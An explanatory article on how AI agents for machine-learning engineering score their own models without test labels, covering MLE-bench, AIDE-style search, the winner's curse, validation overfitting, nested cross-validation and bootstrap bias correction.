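# How AI agents estimate their own performance when test labels are withheld, and how their validation splits mislead them

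## How an agent scores itself without the test labels

An AI agent for machine-learning engineering is a large language model that can write code, run it and read the output. Given a dataset and a prediction task, it returns a file of predictions. Researchers test such agents mostly on old competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a published dataset. The agent receives some examples with known answers (labels) and others without them. An outside program later compares the agent's predictions for the unlabelled examples with the true answers. Until then, the agent must use its own measurements of how well its models perform to decide which one to submit.

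### A small example

Suppose the task is to predict the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area.

| Flat | Floor area (m²) | Rent (€) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 600 |
| B | 38 | 660 |
| C | 50 | 900 |
| D | 55 | 1,000 |
| E | 70 | 1,100 |
| F | 82 | 1,240 |
| G | 45 | withheld |
| H | 75 | withheld |

Flats A to F are the training data. Flats G and H are the official test set, and the agent sees their floor areas but not their rents. The official metric, which turns predictions into a score, is the mean absolute error. This is the average distance in euros between predicted and true rent, so lower is better.

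The agent has two candidate rules, one that copies the rent of the labelled flat closest in size and one that always predicts the average labelled rent. Scoring the first rule on the flats it copies from would be useless, because the closest flat to A is A itself and the error would be zero. So the agent sets some labelled flats aside as a validation split and lets the rule copy only from the rest. With A and D set aside, the rule gives A the rent of B (off by €60) and D the rent of C (off by €100), so its average error is €80. If the agent had set aside C and F instead, the same rule's average error would have been €120.

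Cross-validation reduces this dependence on one split. The agent divides the labelled flats into parts, called folds, holds out each fold in turn, and averages the scores. With the folds A and D, B and E, and C and F, the closest-size rule scores €80, €100 and €120, an average of €100. The average-rent rule averages about €217. So the agent picks the closest-size rule, applies it to G and H using all six labelled flats, and submits €900 and €1,100.

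If the true rents are €780 and €1,260, the official error is €140. The agent expected €100, so its estimate was €40 too low. Its choice was still right, since the average-rent rule would have had an error of €240.

### MLE-bench

Most of the evidence about how agents measure their own performance comes from one benchmark, *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). It turns 75 finished Kaggle competitions into tasks that an agent can attempt offline, such as classifying diseased leaves, predicting taxi fares and marking structures in kidney tissue. The OpenAI team chose the 75 from 5,673 completed competitions by dropping the community-run ones and screening the remaining 586 by hand.

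Kaggle often withholds the test labels even after a competition ends, so the team had to build new test sets for most tasks. They usually held out 10 per cent of the public training examples, kept the labels for grading, and gave the agent the rest. The taxi-fare data has 55 million training rows, and a tenth of that would have been far larger than the original test set, so the team took 9,914 rows to match the original size. For the kidney competition, they used three of the eight public training images as the test set. They held out whole patients for a lung-disease task and the last seven days of transactions for a shopping task. An agent that validates on a random split of rows in those last two tasks measures something different from what the grader measures.

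Human competitors on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a public leaderboard score computed on part of the test data. MLE-bench agents can send a file to a checker as often as they like, but it returns only confirmation that the format is valid or an error message, not a score. Chan and colleagues found that agents often failed to produce a valid submission and did not always call the checker, although their prompts encouraged it.

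After the run, the grading code computes the official metric and finds where the score would have placed on the competition's private leaderboard, which Kaggle uses for final standings. The team avoided the public leaderboards because human entries sometimes overfit to them. Papers often summarize this placing in two ways.

The medal rate is the share of runs that would have won at least a bronze medal. Kaggle's medal thresholds depend on the number of teams. With 1,500 teams, the cutoff is the top 150 for bronze, the top 75 for silver and the top 13 for gold. With fewer than 250 teams, the bronze cutoff is the top 40 per cent.

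Percentile rank is finer. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, compute it as

$$P = \frac{N-R}{N-1}\times 100,$$

where $N$ is the number of leaderboard entries and $R$ the agent's rank, with 1 the best. Rank 51 among 1,000 entries gives about 95. They prefer it because medals hide a lot: an agent that climbs from the 5th to the 55th percentile on a hard task still has no medal, while a tiny change in score next to a threshold can win or lose one. Neither summary converts into the other, or back into the official metric. On a crowded leaderboard a difference in the third decimal place can be worth hundreds of ranks.

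Both summaries are less reliable because the test sets were rebuilt, so the agent and the humans it is ranked against were scored on different examples. The benchmark team checked that Kaggle's sample submissions score similarly on the old and new test sets, and expects the comparison to be more reliable on average across tasks than on any single task.

Scores have risen quickly. In 2024, the best combination Chan and colleagues tried, OpenAI's o1-preview model inside the AIDE search program, won medals in 16.9 per cent of attempts. By 2026, the AIRA2 system reached 76.7 per cent on a subset of 30 competitions, using eight GPUs and 72 hours per task.

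### One run of a search agent

AIDE is the ancestor of many later systems, and its way of measuring candidates came along with it. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, treat machine-learning engineering as an optimization problem. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of possible scripts and $h(s)$ the score of script $s$, for instance its validation accuracy. The aim is to find

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s\in\mathcal{S}} h(s).$$

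A fixed search program stores every script and its score in a tree and decides which script to work on next. The language model drafts scripts from scratch, debugs ones that crashed, and improves ones that work. Each improvement makes a single change.

A run on a full-sized version of the rent task might go as follows (the numbers are invented). The program first has the model write three drafts. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt AIDE to study its parts in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They instruct the model to write one self-contained script that trains a model, prints a 5-fold cross-validation score, and saves predictions for the official test set in submission.csv. In this example, the first script prints an error of €96, the second crashes and the program stores the error log, and the third prints €104. A second language model, GPT-4o in their experiments,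 reads each script's output and extracts the score.

With the drafts done, the program returns to the crashed script. The model repairs it, and the repaired script prints an error of €91. This is now the best working script, so the program prompts the model to improve it. The model adds a feature based on the postcode, and the error falls to €88. In the next version, the model also replaces the five folds with a single held-out tenth of the data, and the script prints €84. The program records €84 as the new best score and builds on that version from then on. The search continues until the time runs out, which is 24 hours in the standard MLE-bench setting, and the program then submits the predictions of the script with the best recorded score. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) visualizes one search that produced 30 scripts.

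Nothing outside this loop checks the candidates. The agent's own code makes the validation split. AIDE's prompts include a short preview of the data, partly to help the model choose a split, and Jiang and colleagues note that this split is separate from the test set they hold back for grading. The agent's code also implements the metric, which is easy for mean absolute error but much harder for some of Kaggle's specialized scoring rules. The script then prints its score as text, and another model interprets that text to get the recorded score. If the script prints the training error by mistake, or prints several numbers and the model picks the wrong one, the search program has no second source to check the score against.

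The formula above does not show this, because it writes $h$ as one function applied to every script. In Toledo and colleagues' more general description, the operation that creates or modifies a candidate also defines its score, so there is no global scoring function. They prompt the language model to keep its evaluation consistent with earlier attempts, but nothing enforces this. In the invented run, €88 and €84 came from different procedures, and the search program cannot separate the improvement due to the predictive model from the improvement due to the new split.

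Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that, in practice, random splitting lets weaker candidates survive by luck, output parsing sometimes misses the score or extracts the wrong one, and bugs inflate scores. They also saw evaluation code that produced a perfect validation score whatever the split. A greedy search always refines the highest-scoring candidate, and no correctly scored candidate can overtake a perfect score, so the search keeps refining the faulty candidate for the rest of the run.

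### One session, one pipeline

The outer search program is optional. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave a language model a file system and a command line and let it work in a single session for the whole 24 hours. Whenever it stopped, they sent it a short prompt to continue. The agent, which they named Malena, could register any number of submission files but received no test scores.

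Malena typically built one general pipeline early and spent the remaining hours varying it. Each attempt reused the code for loading data, preprocessing and splitting off validation examples. By contrast, in the method the same team calls Best-of-N, separate sessions each start from nothing, write their own validation code and submit one file. The final choice is made by comparing the sessions' self-reported scores.

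In both cases the team compared the submission that had the best self-reported validation score with the one that had the best hidden test score. Under Best-of-N, the self-selected submission scored 6.8 percentile points below the best available. For Malena the gap was 1.9 points, the smallest of the methods compared. The team presumes this gap is small because reusing the exact validation pipeline keeps the scores comparable.

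That explanation is plausible and fits how the search loop works, but the comparison does not isolate it. Variations on one pipeline are likely to be more alike than solutions from independent sessions, and when candidates are nearly equal, a poor choice makes little difference to the result. An experiment could separate these explanations by holding the candidates fixed and changing only how they are scored.

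In the single session, the agent still writes the split and the metric code and reports its own score. If the shared pipeline inflates one candidate's score, it may well inflate all of them.

### Two different errors

A flattering pipeline and a bad choice are separate problems, and they need separate names. For candidate $i$, let $t_i$ be its score on the official test set and $v_i$ its validation score, with higher scores better. The validation–test gap is

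$$e_i = v_i - t_i,$$

the amount by which validation overstates that candidate. It is an error of estimation. Now let $c$ be the candidate with the best validation score in a run, and $b$ the candidate with the best test score. The selection gap is $t_b - t_c$, the performance lost by submitting $c$ when $b$ was available.

Four invented candidates show how the two come apart. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

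| Candidate | Official test | Validation, first run | Validation, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 80 | 85 | 88 |
| X | 82 | 87 | 83 |
| Y | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Z | 83 | 88 | 86 |

In the first run, validation overstates every candidate's score by 5 points. The agent submits Y, expects 90 and gets 85. Its forecast is wrong, but Y was the best candidate, so the selection gap is zero. In the second run, validation overstates scores by only 3 points on average, but the errors are uneven: 8 points for W, 1 for X, none for Y and 3 for Z. The agent submits W, expects 88 and gets 80, which is 5 points less than Y would have scored.

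A line of algebra gives the general rule. The agent chose $c$ over $b$, so $v_c \ge v_b$, which is the same as $t_c + e_c \ge t_b + e_b$. Rearranging,

$$t_b - t_c \le e_c - e_b.$$

The selection gap is at most the difference between the error on the chosen candidate and the error on the best one. If the agent overestimates every candidate by the same amount, that amount cancels out. In the second run, the bound is 8 − 0 = 8 points and the actual gap is 5. A run with only one candidate therefore has no selection gap, however badly the agent misjudges that candidate.

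A company deciding whether a model is good enough to use needs an accurate estimate of its performance, and the 5-point overestimate shared by the candidates in the first run could lead it to deploy a model it shouldn't. A benchmark grader never looks at the agent's estimate, so the agent's score falls only if it chooses a worse candidate. Overestimating performance and choosing the wrong candidate are still connected, because picking the highest validation score tends to select candidates whose scores are well above their true performance by chance.

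The selection gap has already appeared in benchmark results. Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o for 100 hours and graded its current best attempt every hour. The number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced better candidates, which were still in its search tree, with ones that had higher validation scores but lower test scores. The team attributed the losses to AIDE's "imperfect method" of selecting a best attempt.

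An agent cannot calculate its own selection gap because that requires every candidate's test score. An experimenter who has the labels can calculate it by comparing the agent's choice with the candidate that has the best test score. Picking that best-scoring candidate is called oracle selection. It is a slightly unfair standard because it also benefits from candidates that were lucky on the test set, so some of the measured gap would remain under any selection method that doesn't use test scores.

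The literature does not distinguish the two errors by name. Toledo and colleagues define the "generalization gap" as the difference between validation and test scores, which is the validation–test gap. One of their charts compares the medals an agent would have won if its validation scores had been its test scores with the medals it did win. Yet their headline figure for the gap's effect, 9 to 13 percentage points of medal rate, is the gain from having an oracle select the final submission. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also define the term as a divergence between validation and test metrics, but then track the distance to an oracle in percentile points. Brilliantov and colleagues write "selection gap" for Best-of-N and "validation gap" for Malena, apparently for the same quantity. A reported gap of 10 points may therefore mean that agents overrate their models by 10 points, or that they lose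 10 points by ranking them in the wrong order, and readers can tell which only from the description of the experiment.

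## Why the best of many validation scores is too high

An agent that submits its highest-scoring candidate will usually overestimate that candidate's performance, even if the validation code has no bugs and the validation examples are a fair sample of future data. Choosing the highest score causes this error, and a few formulas give its size. The formulas don't cover the separate errors caused by unrepresentative splits or by leakage (using information that would be unavailable when making real predictions).

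### Sampling error

Take a classifier that gets 80 per cent of all possible examples right. Its score on a particular validation split depends on which examples happen to be in it. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the split has $n$ examples, the typical size of this accident, the standard error, is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $p = 0.80$ and $n = 2{,}000$, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so 95 splits in 100 would give a score between roughly 78.2 and 81.8. With 200 examples, it is 2.8 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples.

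The official test set also has sampling error. On 500 test examples, a classifier with a true accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 1.8 points, so even an agent that knew its true accuracy would often miss the official score by a point or two. The official score is as likely to be above the true accuracy as below it, because the agent chooses its candidate without using the test labels. The calculations below therefore use a candidate's true accuracy as its expected test score.

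### The best of fifty

Suppose the agent has 50 candidates, each with a true accuracy of exactly 80 per cent, and their validation errors are independent. Some will score above 80 by luck, and the agent will pick the luckiest. Let $m$ be the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. With 2,000 validation examples, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the best of the 50 scores will be too high by about 2.25 × 0.9, or 2 points, on average. The agent therefore expects 82 per cent accuracy but gets 80. Its selection gap in true accuracy is zero because all the candidates are equally good.

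Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described it for decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and ranks them. With three options of equal value, the top estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart. When they are one standard error apart, it averages 0.54 standard errors, and the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. The original article reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

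Fifty candidates from one agent rarely have independent errors. A blurred photograph or a mislabelled row tends to defeat most of them together. If the errors of any two candidates have correlation $\rho$, each error splits into a part that all candidates share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally and averages out to zero over many splits. Only the candidate's own part gives luck something to choose from, so the inflation becomes

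$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m.$$

At $\rho = 0.75$ the inflation falls by half, from 2 points to 1. For two classifiers with 80 per cent accuracy, a correlation of 0.75 means that exactly one of them is right on 8 per cent of the examples, compared with 32 per cent if their mistakes were independent. Two versions of the same pipeline may well differ on fewer than 8 per cent, which would make the inflation even smaller.

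### When some candidates really are better

An agent searches because it hopes that some candidates are better than others. Suppose their true accuracies vary around an average with standard deviation $\tau$, and validation adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, both normally distributed. A candidate whose validation score is $d$ points above the average has got there partly by merit and partly by luck. The best estimate of its real advantage is

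$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,d.$$

The highest of $K$ validation scores is on average $m\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the mean. Substituting that for $d$ gives the winner's real advantage, and the remainder is inflation:

$$\text{true gain}=\frac{\tau^2 m}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}},\qquad \text{inflation}=\frac{\sigma^2 m}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive these expressions in a form that allows for shared errors, which in our notation replaces $\sigma^2$ with $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The table covers 50 candidates with $\tau$ = 1 point. The last column is the expected shortfall against the truly best of the 50, a candidate 2.25 points above average.

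| Validation examples | Correlation of errors | True gain (points) | Inflation (points) | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 2.05 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.75 | 6.00 | 1.50 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 0.95 |

In the third row, if the average candidate has an accuracy of 80 per cent, the agent sees a validation score of 86.75 and submits a model whose true accuracy is 80.75. Selecting by validation score still helped, because a candidate picked at random would have been 0.75 points worse on average, but only a ninth of the 6.75-point lead the agent measured was real.

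Trying more candidates doesn't change that proportion, because both formulas contain the same factor $m$. If the agent in the third row tried 1,000 candidates instead of 50, its true gain would rise from 0.75 to 1.08 points and its inflation from 6.0 to 8.6. The proportion does change with more validation examples or a higher correlation between the errors.

Published figures for the winner's curse use different baselines. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that some researchers compare the winning estimate with the true value of the selected option, while others compare it with the true value of the best option. In the third row, the first method gives 6 points and the second gives 4.5, and the 1.5-point difference is the selection gap.

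Hu and Tang tested their model on small Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the language model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of validation items. The researchers also scored the versions on 600 other items. In the first round, when no earlier choice had depended on the validation items, validation scores overstated the accepted versions' gains by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256. Hu and Tang's model gave averages of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3, but it was several points off on some individual tasks.

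Over whole runs, which reused the same validation items in every round, the final validation score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The researchers also examined GEPA, a program that evolves the instructions of a language-model system and returns the version with the best validation score. With 16 validation items, the validation score improved by 38.8 points on a question-classification task, while the real improvement was 19.2 points. On a banking task, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. On grade-school mathematics, the validation score rose by 6.2 points, but the returned version was 0.9 points worse.

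These experiments also exposed a weakness in assuming a normal distribution. Most rewrites had small effects but a few were catastrophic, so the formula overstated how reliable the measured differences were. Something similar should happen with agents that write code. A few broken candidates increase $\tau$ without adding any good ones, but only the spread among the serious contenders matters when choosing the best.

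### Comparing scores from one split and from several

When an agent scores two candidates on the same examples, it can ignore every example that both get right or both get wrong. Only the disagreements affect the difference. If exactly one candidate is right on a share $q$ of the examples, and the true difference in accuracy is $\Delta$, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

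For the pair above that disagrees on 8 per cent of 2,000 examples, this comes to 0.63 points. If the agent scores the two candidates on different splits of 2,000 examples each, their sampling errors don't cancel and the standard error is 1.26 points. A candidate that is truly 1 point better then scores higher 79 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent on a shared split, which statisticians call a paired comparison. To match the paired comparison's precision with separate splits, the agent would need four times as many validation examples for each candidate.

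Changing the split causes a second problem. Some splits are easier than others, so a search that keeps the highest score so far selects for easy splits as well as good models. On a single fixed split, all the candidates share any such advantage, so it cancels when they are compared. This is the statistical basis for Brilliantov and colleagues' explanation of why their single-session agent, which kept reusing one validation pipeline, had a small selection gap.

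Even with paired comparisons, an agent that accepts only changes that look like improvements will overestimate their benefit on average. Hu and Tang consider a change that is harmful by exactly one standard error. Noise makes it look beneficial 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high. With the paired standard error of 0.63 points, the agent would sometimes accept a change that lowers accuracy by 0.63 points, and the measured gain in those cases would average about 0.3 points.

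### When the estimate is too low

Cross-validation can also underestimate how well the submission will perform. In 5-fold cross-validation, each model trains on 80 per cent of the labelled data. If the agent then refits the chosen model on all of it, the submitted model has trained on more examples than any of the models whose scores the agent averaged. In the rent example, the closest-size rule could copy from only four flats during cross-validation, but from six when it made its predictions. If the extra data improves the model, the cross-validation estimate is pessimistic.

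The effect is usually modest with ordinary cross-validation, as *Estimating misclassification error* found in simulations with few input variables. It can be larger if the agent holds out half the data, a case that Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) discuss in *Model validation in machine learning*. Its size depends on how quickly the model would still improve with more training data, which the agent doesn't know.

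So the agent's score contains two errors with opposite signs. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* that nobody can know in advance which will be larger, although optimism tends to dominate when the agent tries many candidates and uses many folds. The errors can also cancel by coincidence. In an example from *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict chemical properties from molecular structure, leaving out 40 per cent of the data at a time underestimated the true error and leaving out 80 per cent overestimated it. Some fraction in between would have given exactly the right estimate, but that fraction depends on the dataset, the method and the number of models compared. A validation–test gap near zero is therefore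 weak evidence that an agent's procedure is sound.

### A guarantee for candidates fixed in advance

The formulas so far give averages. A different piece of mathematics limits how bad the error can be. For a single candidate that the agent fixes before seeing any validation labels, with validation accuracy $v$ and true accuracy $t$, Hoeffding's inequality states that

$$\Pr\big(|v-t|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

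With $K$ such candidates, the chance that at least one score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 50 candidates, 2,000 examples and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is 4.4 points. With at least 95 per cent probability, all 50 scores, including the winner's, are within 4.4 points of their true values. This holds however the candidates' errors are correlated. Because $K$ appears inside a logarithm, a million candidates would widen the margin only to 6.6 points. With 50 candidates but only 200 validation examples, it would be 13.8 points. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), who build on this result in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, note that a sharper inequality for right-or-wrong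 scoring can shrink such margins by up to about half when accuracy is far from 50 per cent.

The guarantee fails for a searching agent because its candidates are not fixed in advance. The agent writes its second script after seeing the first script's score, so the second script depends on the validation labels. For the union bound to hold, $K$ would have to count every script the agent might have written under any sequence of scores. A score on 2,000 examples can take 2,001 values, so there are $2001^{49}$ possible histories after 49 scores, and each could lead to a different fiftieth candidate. With that number as $K$, the margin grows to about 31 points, which is too wide to be useful.

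The real error may be smaller than 31 points. The calculation allows for an agent that reacts differently to every tiny change in a score, and real agents may use much less of the information. Bounds based on description length replace the huge count with a smaller one when a short message can specify the final candidate.

### Selection bias in cross-validation

Averaging over folds makes each score less noisy, but the lowest of many cross-validated errors is still too low. Varma and Simon (2006) showed this with simulated data in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, and 6,000 random features that imitated gene measurements but carried no information about the class. Any classifier will be wrong half the time on such data. They tried many settings of a classifier on each dataset and kept the one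 with the lowest cross-validated error. That error averaged 37.8 per cent for one type of classifier and 41.7 per cent for another. On more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 points too low.

If $K$ settings all have the same true error, and each estimate independently has an even chance of falling below it, the lowest estimate falls below it with probability $1-(1/2)^K$. For five settings, that probability is about 97 per cent.

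In the batch model with $\tau$ and $\sigma$, selecting the top score never hurts on average. Gradual tuning can hurt, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. They generated a thousand datasets of 64 examples and adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its cross-validation error. That error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly climbed, as the tuning began to fit peculiarities of the 64 examples. Validation overfitting is this continued improvement in validation scores without a matching improvement on new data.

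Validation scores can become more misleading when a model has more settings to tune. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that has one scaling parameter for all input features with a version that has a separate one for each feature. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with ideal settings it could not do worse. But on a heart dataset with 170 training examples, it had the better cross-validation criterion (37.0 against 42.6, lower being better) and the worse test error (22.8 per cent against 16.7). An agent that relied on validation scores would have chosen the second version, and its test error would have been about 6 percentage points higher.

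They argue that a selection criterion needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be right on average. A biased estimate that is off by a similar amount for every setting can still identify the best one, whereas the setting favored by an unbiased but noisy estimate changes from sample to sample. For the same reason, an agent that repeats cross-validation on several partitions can make better choices even if the average score stays just as optimistic.

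The bias in the reported number was smaller on real data with more examples. Across 13 benchmark datasets, Cawley and Talbot tuned two settings on all the data and then ran cross-validation with those settings fixed. Compared with tuning again inside each fold, this made the error look lower on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. That is far less than the 12 points in Varma and Simon's noise experiment, but it is still about as large as many differences between competing algorithms, so it can change a ranking.

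### What cross-validation estimates

Even with one candidate and no selection, cross-validation measures something slightly different from what the agent wants to know, which is the error of the model it is about to submit. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression the estimate is closer to the average error of models fitted to many training sets from the same population.

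Their central theorem is that, with the input features held fixed and normally distributed noise in the answers, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the fitted model. Cross-validation on a second dataset, with the same inputs but different random noise in its answers, would be just as informative about that model's error. If an agent's training sample happened to produce an unusually bad model, the cross-validation score would not reveal it. The proof covers only linear regression, so it suggests but does not prove that the complicated models agents build have the same problem.

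The usual error bars are also too narrow. The standard calculation treats the errors on individual examples as independent, but each example helps train the models that predict the others. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, Bates and colleagues found that intervals meant to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. No formula can fully correct this, because earlier work had proved that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of its own variance. When an agent prints "0.842 ± 0.004" from five fold scores, the 0.004 measures how much the folds differ, not how uncertain the estimate is.

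### Corrections and their costs

All the corrections for selection bias separate two uses of cross-validation, choosing a model and assessing it. Stone was the first to distinguish them clearly, according to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*.

The simplest fix is to reserve a final set of labelled examples, ignore it during the search, and score only the chosen candidate on it. This leaves fewer examples for selection. Suppose an agent with 2,000 validation examples uses 1,000 to select and keeps 1,000 for the final estimate. In the example with 50 candidates, $\tau$ = 1 point and independent errors, its true gain falls from about 1.7 points to 1.4, but its final estimate is unbiased, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. This is probably worthwhile before a real deployment, but not on a benchmark that grades only the submission.

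The reserved set works only once, because if the agent resumes the search after a poor result, the set becomes another validation split. Even a small reserved set helps. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 items that had played no part in selection, at about a tenth of the search's evaluation budget. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

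Nested cross-validation uses all the data but costs much more computation. An outer loop holds out one fold at a time. On the remaining folds, the whole selection procedure runs from the beginning, with its own inner cross-validation, and the winner predicts the held-out fold. The average over the outer folds estimates how well the procedure as a whole performs. With $F$ outer folds, $F-1$ inner folds and $K$ candidates, Tsamardinos and colleagues count

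$$F^2K+F+1$$

model fits, including those for the final model. For five folds and 50 candidates that is 1,256, against 251 for plain cross-validation followed by a refit.

On Varma and Simon's noise data, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2 per cent, much closer to the true 50 than the tuned estimate of 37.8. A likely cause of the excess over 50 is that removing one sample from two classes of 20 leaves that sample's class in the minority, which can bias the classifier against it. Varma and Simon attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an extra sample of noise doesn't help a classifier predict the labels. On data with real differences between the classes, the nested estimate was 35.3 per cent and the true error was 32.0.

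An AI agent would need more computation for a nested estimate than the 1,256 fits. Varma and Simon require repeating every step of model building inside each outer fold, and for an agent those steps include reading the data, inventing features and writing the scripts. Rerunning the 50 scripts from a finished search fold by fold isn't enough, because the agent wrote them after seeing scores that depended on all the labels. A proper nested estimate with five outer folds would take five fresh searches plus the final one, or six days instead of one at the standard 24 hours per search. Bates and colleagues use the name nested cross-validation for a different method, which widens the confidence interval for a fixed fitting procedure and does not remove selection bias.

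Tsamardinos and colleagues designed an alternative that needs less computation, called bootstrap bias correction. It starts from a table of the predictions that each candidate made for examples outside its training folds, with one row per labelled example and one column per candidate. The program draws rows at random with replacement until it has as many as the original table, and picks the candidate that does best on them. It then scores that candidate on the rows it never drew, about 37 per cent of the table. The average score over several hundred repetitions estimates how well a candidate selected this way does on examples that were not used to select it.

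The bootstrap correction needs no extra data and trains no extra models. In simulations with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 candidates, uncorrected cross-validation overestimated accuracy by as much as 17 points. The bootstrap estimate was slightly pessimistic, on average 1.3 points more so than nested cross-validation and at worst 3.4 points more. An earlier shortcut, which estimates the bias separately in each fold, is less reliable. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that with one example per fold, it can turn an estimated error of 70 per cent into 140 per cent.

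An agent could apply the bootstrap only if it saved every candidate's predictions on the same examples, but the search programs described earlier keep only a score. The bootstrap also repeats only the final choice among finished candidates, not the process of writing them, so it does not correct for any influence of earlier scores on later scripts.

Finally, an agent can shrink the winning score using the formula for true gain. The variance of the candidates' validation scores should be about $\tau^2+\sigma^2$, so subtracting the known sampling variance gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. With 2,000 examples and independent errors, the scores in the worked example have a variance of about 1.8, of which 0.8 is noise, so the agent would cut a measured lead of 3 points to 1.7. This takes little computation, but it works worst where the bias is largest. With 200 examples the variance is about 9, of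 which 8 is noise, and an estimate of that variance from 50 candidates is uncertain by about 1.8. The estimate of $\tau^2$ is then 1 plus or minus 1.8, so the agent cannot tell whether its candidates differ at all. Hu and Tang saw a similar problem with 16 validation items. Shrinkage removed most of the average overstatement across 151 runs, but the average error on individual tasks still ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 too high.

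## What happens when a fixed validation set is used again and again

With more than 50 submissions, someone trying to cheat could push the validation score further from the model's true accuracy than the worst-case margin of 31 points on 2,000 validation examples. On a yes-or-no task with exact accuracy scores, changing a single prediction raises or lowers the score by one example, which reveals that example's label. After 2,001 submissions, the cheat knows all 2,000 labels and can score 100 per cent with a model that has learned nothing.

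People and programs that are only trying to build a good model rarely overfit the validation set as badly as the worst case allows. When the validation set was large and its labels were hidden, even scoring against it thousands of times usually inflated scores by no more than a point or two. Larger inflation mostly involves small validation sets or agents that could read the validation labels, and an agent that makes its own split may well have both problems.

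### Kaggle leaderboards and new test sets

During a Kaggle competition, the public leaderboard works as a reused validation set. Kaggle divides the test examples into two parts, usually at random. It shows competitors their scores on the public part straight away and their scores on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

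They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In most of these, public and private accuracy differed by less than 2 points on average, and the differences were spread evenly around zero, as expected from chance. Public and private scores rose together even in the competition with the most submissions, which had 35,247. Overfitting should be worst among the submissions with the highest public scores, so they also examined the top 10 per cent. Among these, public and private scores differed by about a point in two of the four largest competitions, but in one of the two the private score was higher.

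In a more sensitive test, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how large the gaps between public and private scores would be if only the random division of examples caused them. Large gaps were more common than this calculation predicted, especially among the top submissions. Some overfitting probably occurred, but it may have been tiny, since 200,000 test examples are enough to detect even a tiny effect.

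Five of the 34 competitions had clearly larger gaps. In one, the organizers had not divided the examples at random. The other four had very little test data: a public set of 90 examples, private sets of 209 and 100, and a set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting. An agent with a few thousand labelled rows cannot set aside that many. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later survey of the platform, also found that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variance.

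Academic benchmarks have been reused for even longer. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures for about a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested existing models on new pictures in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected the new pictures by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

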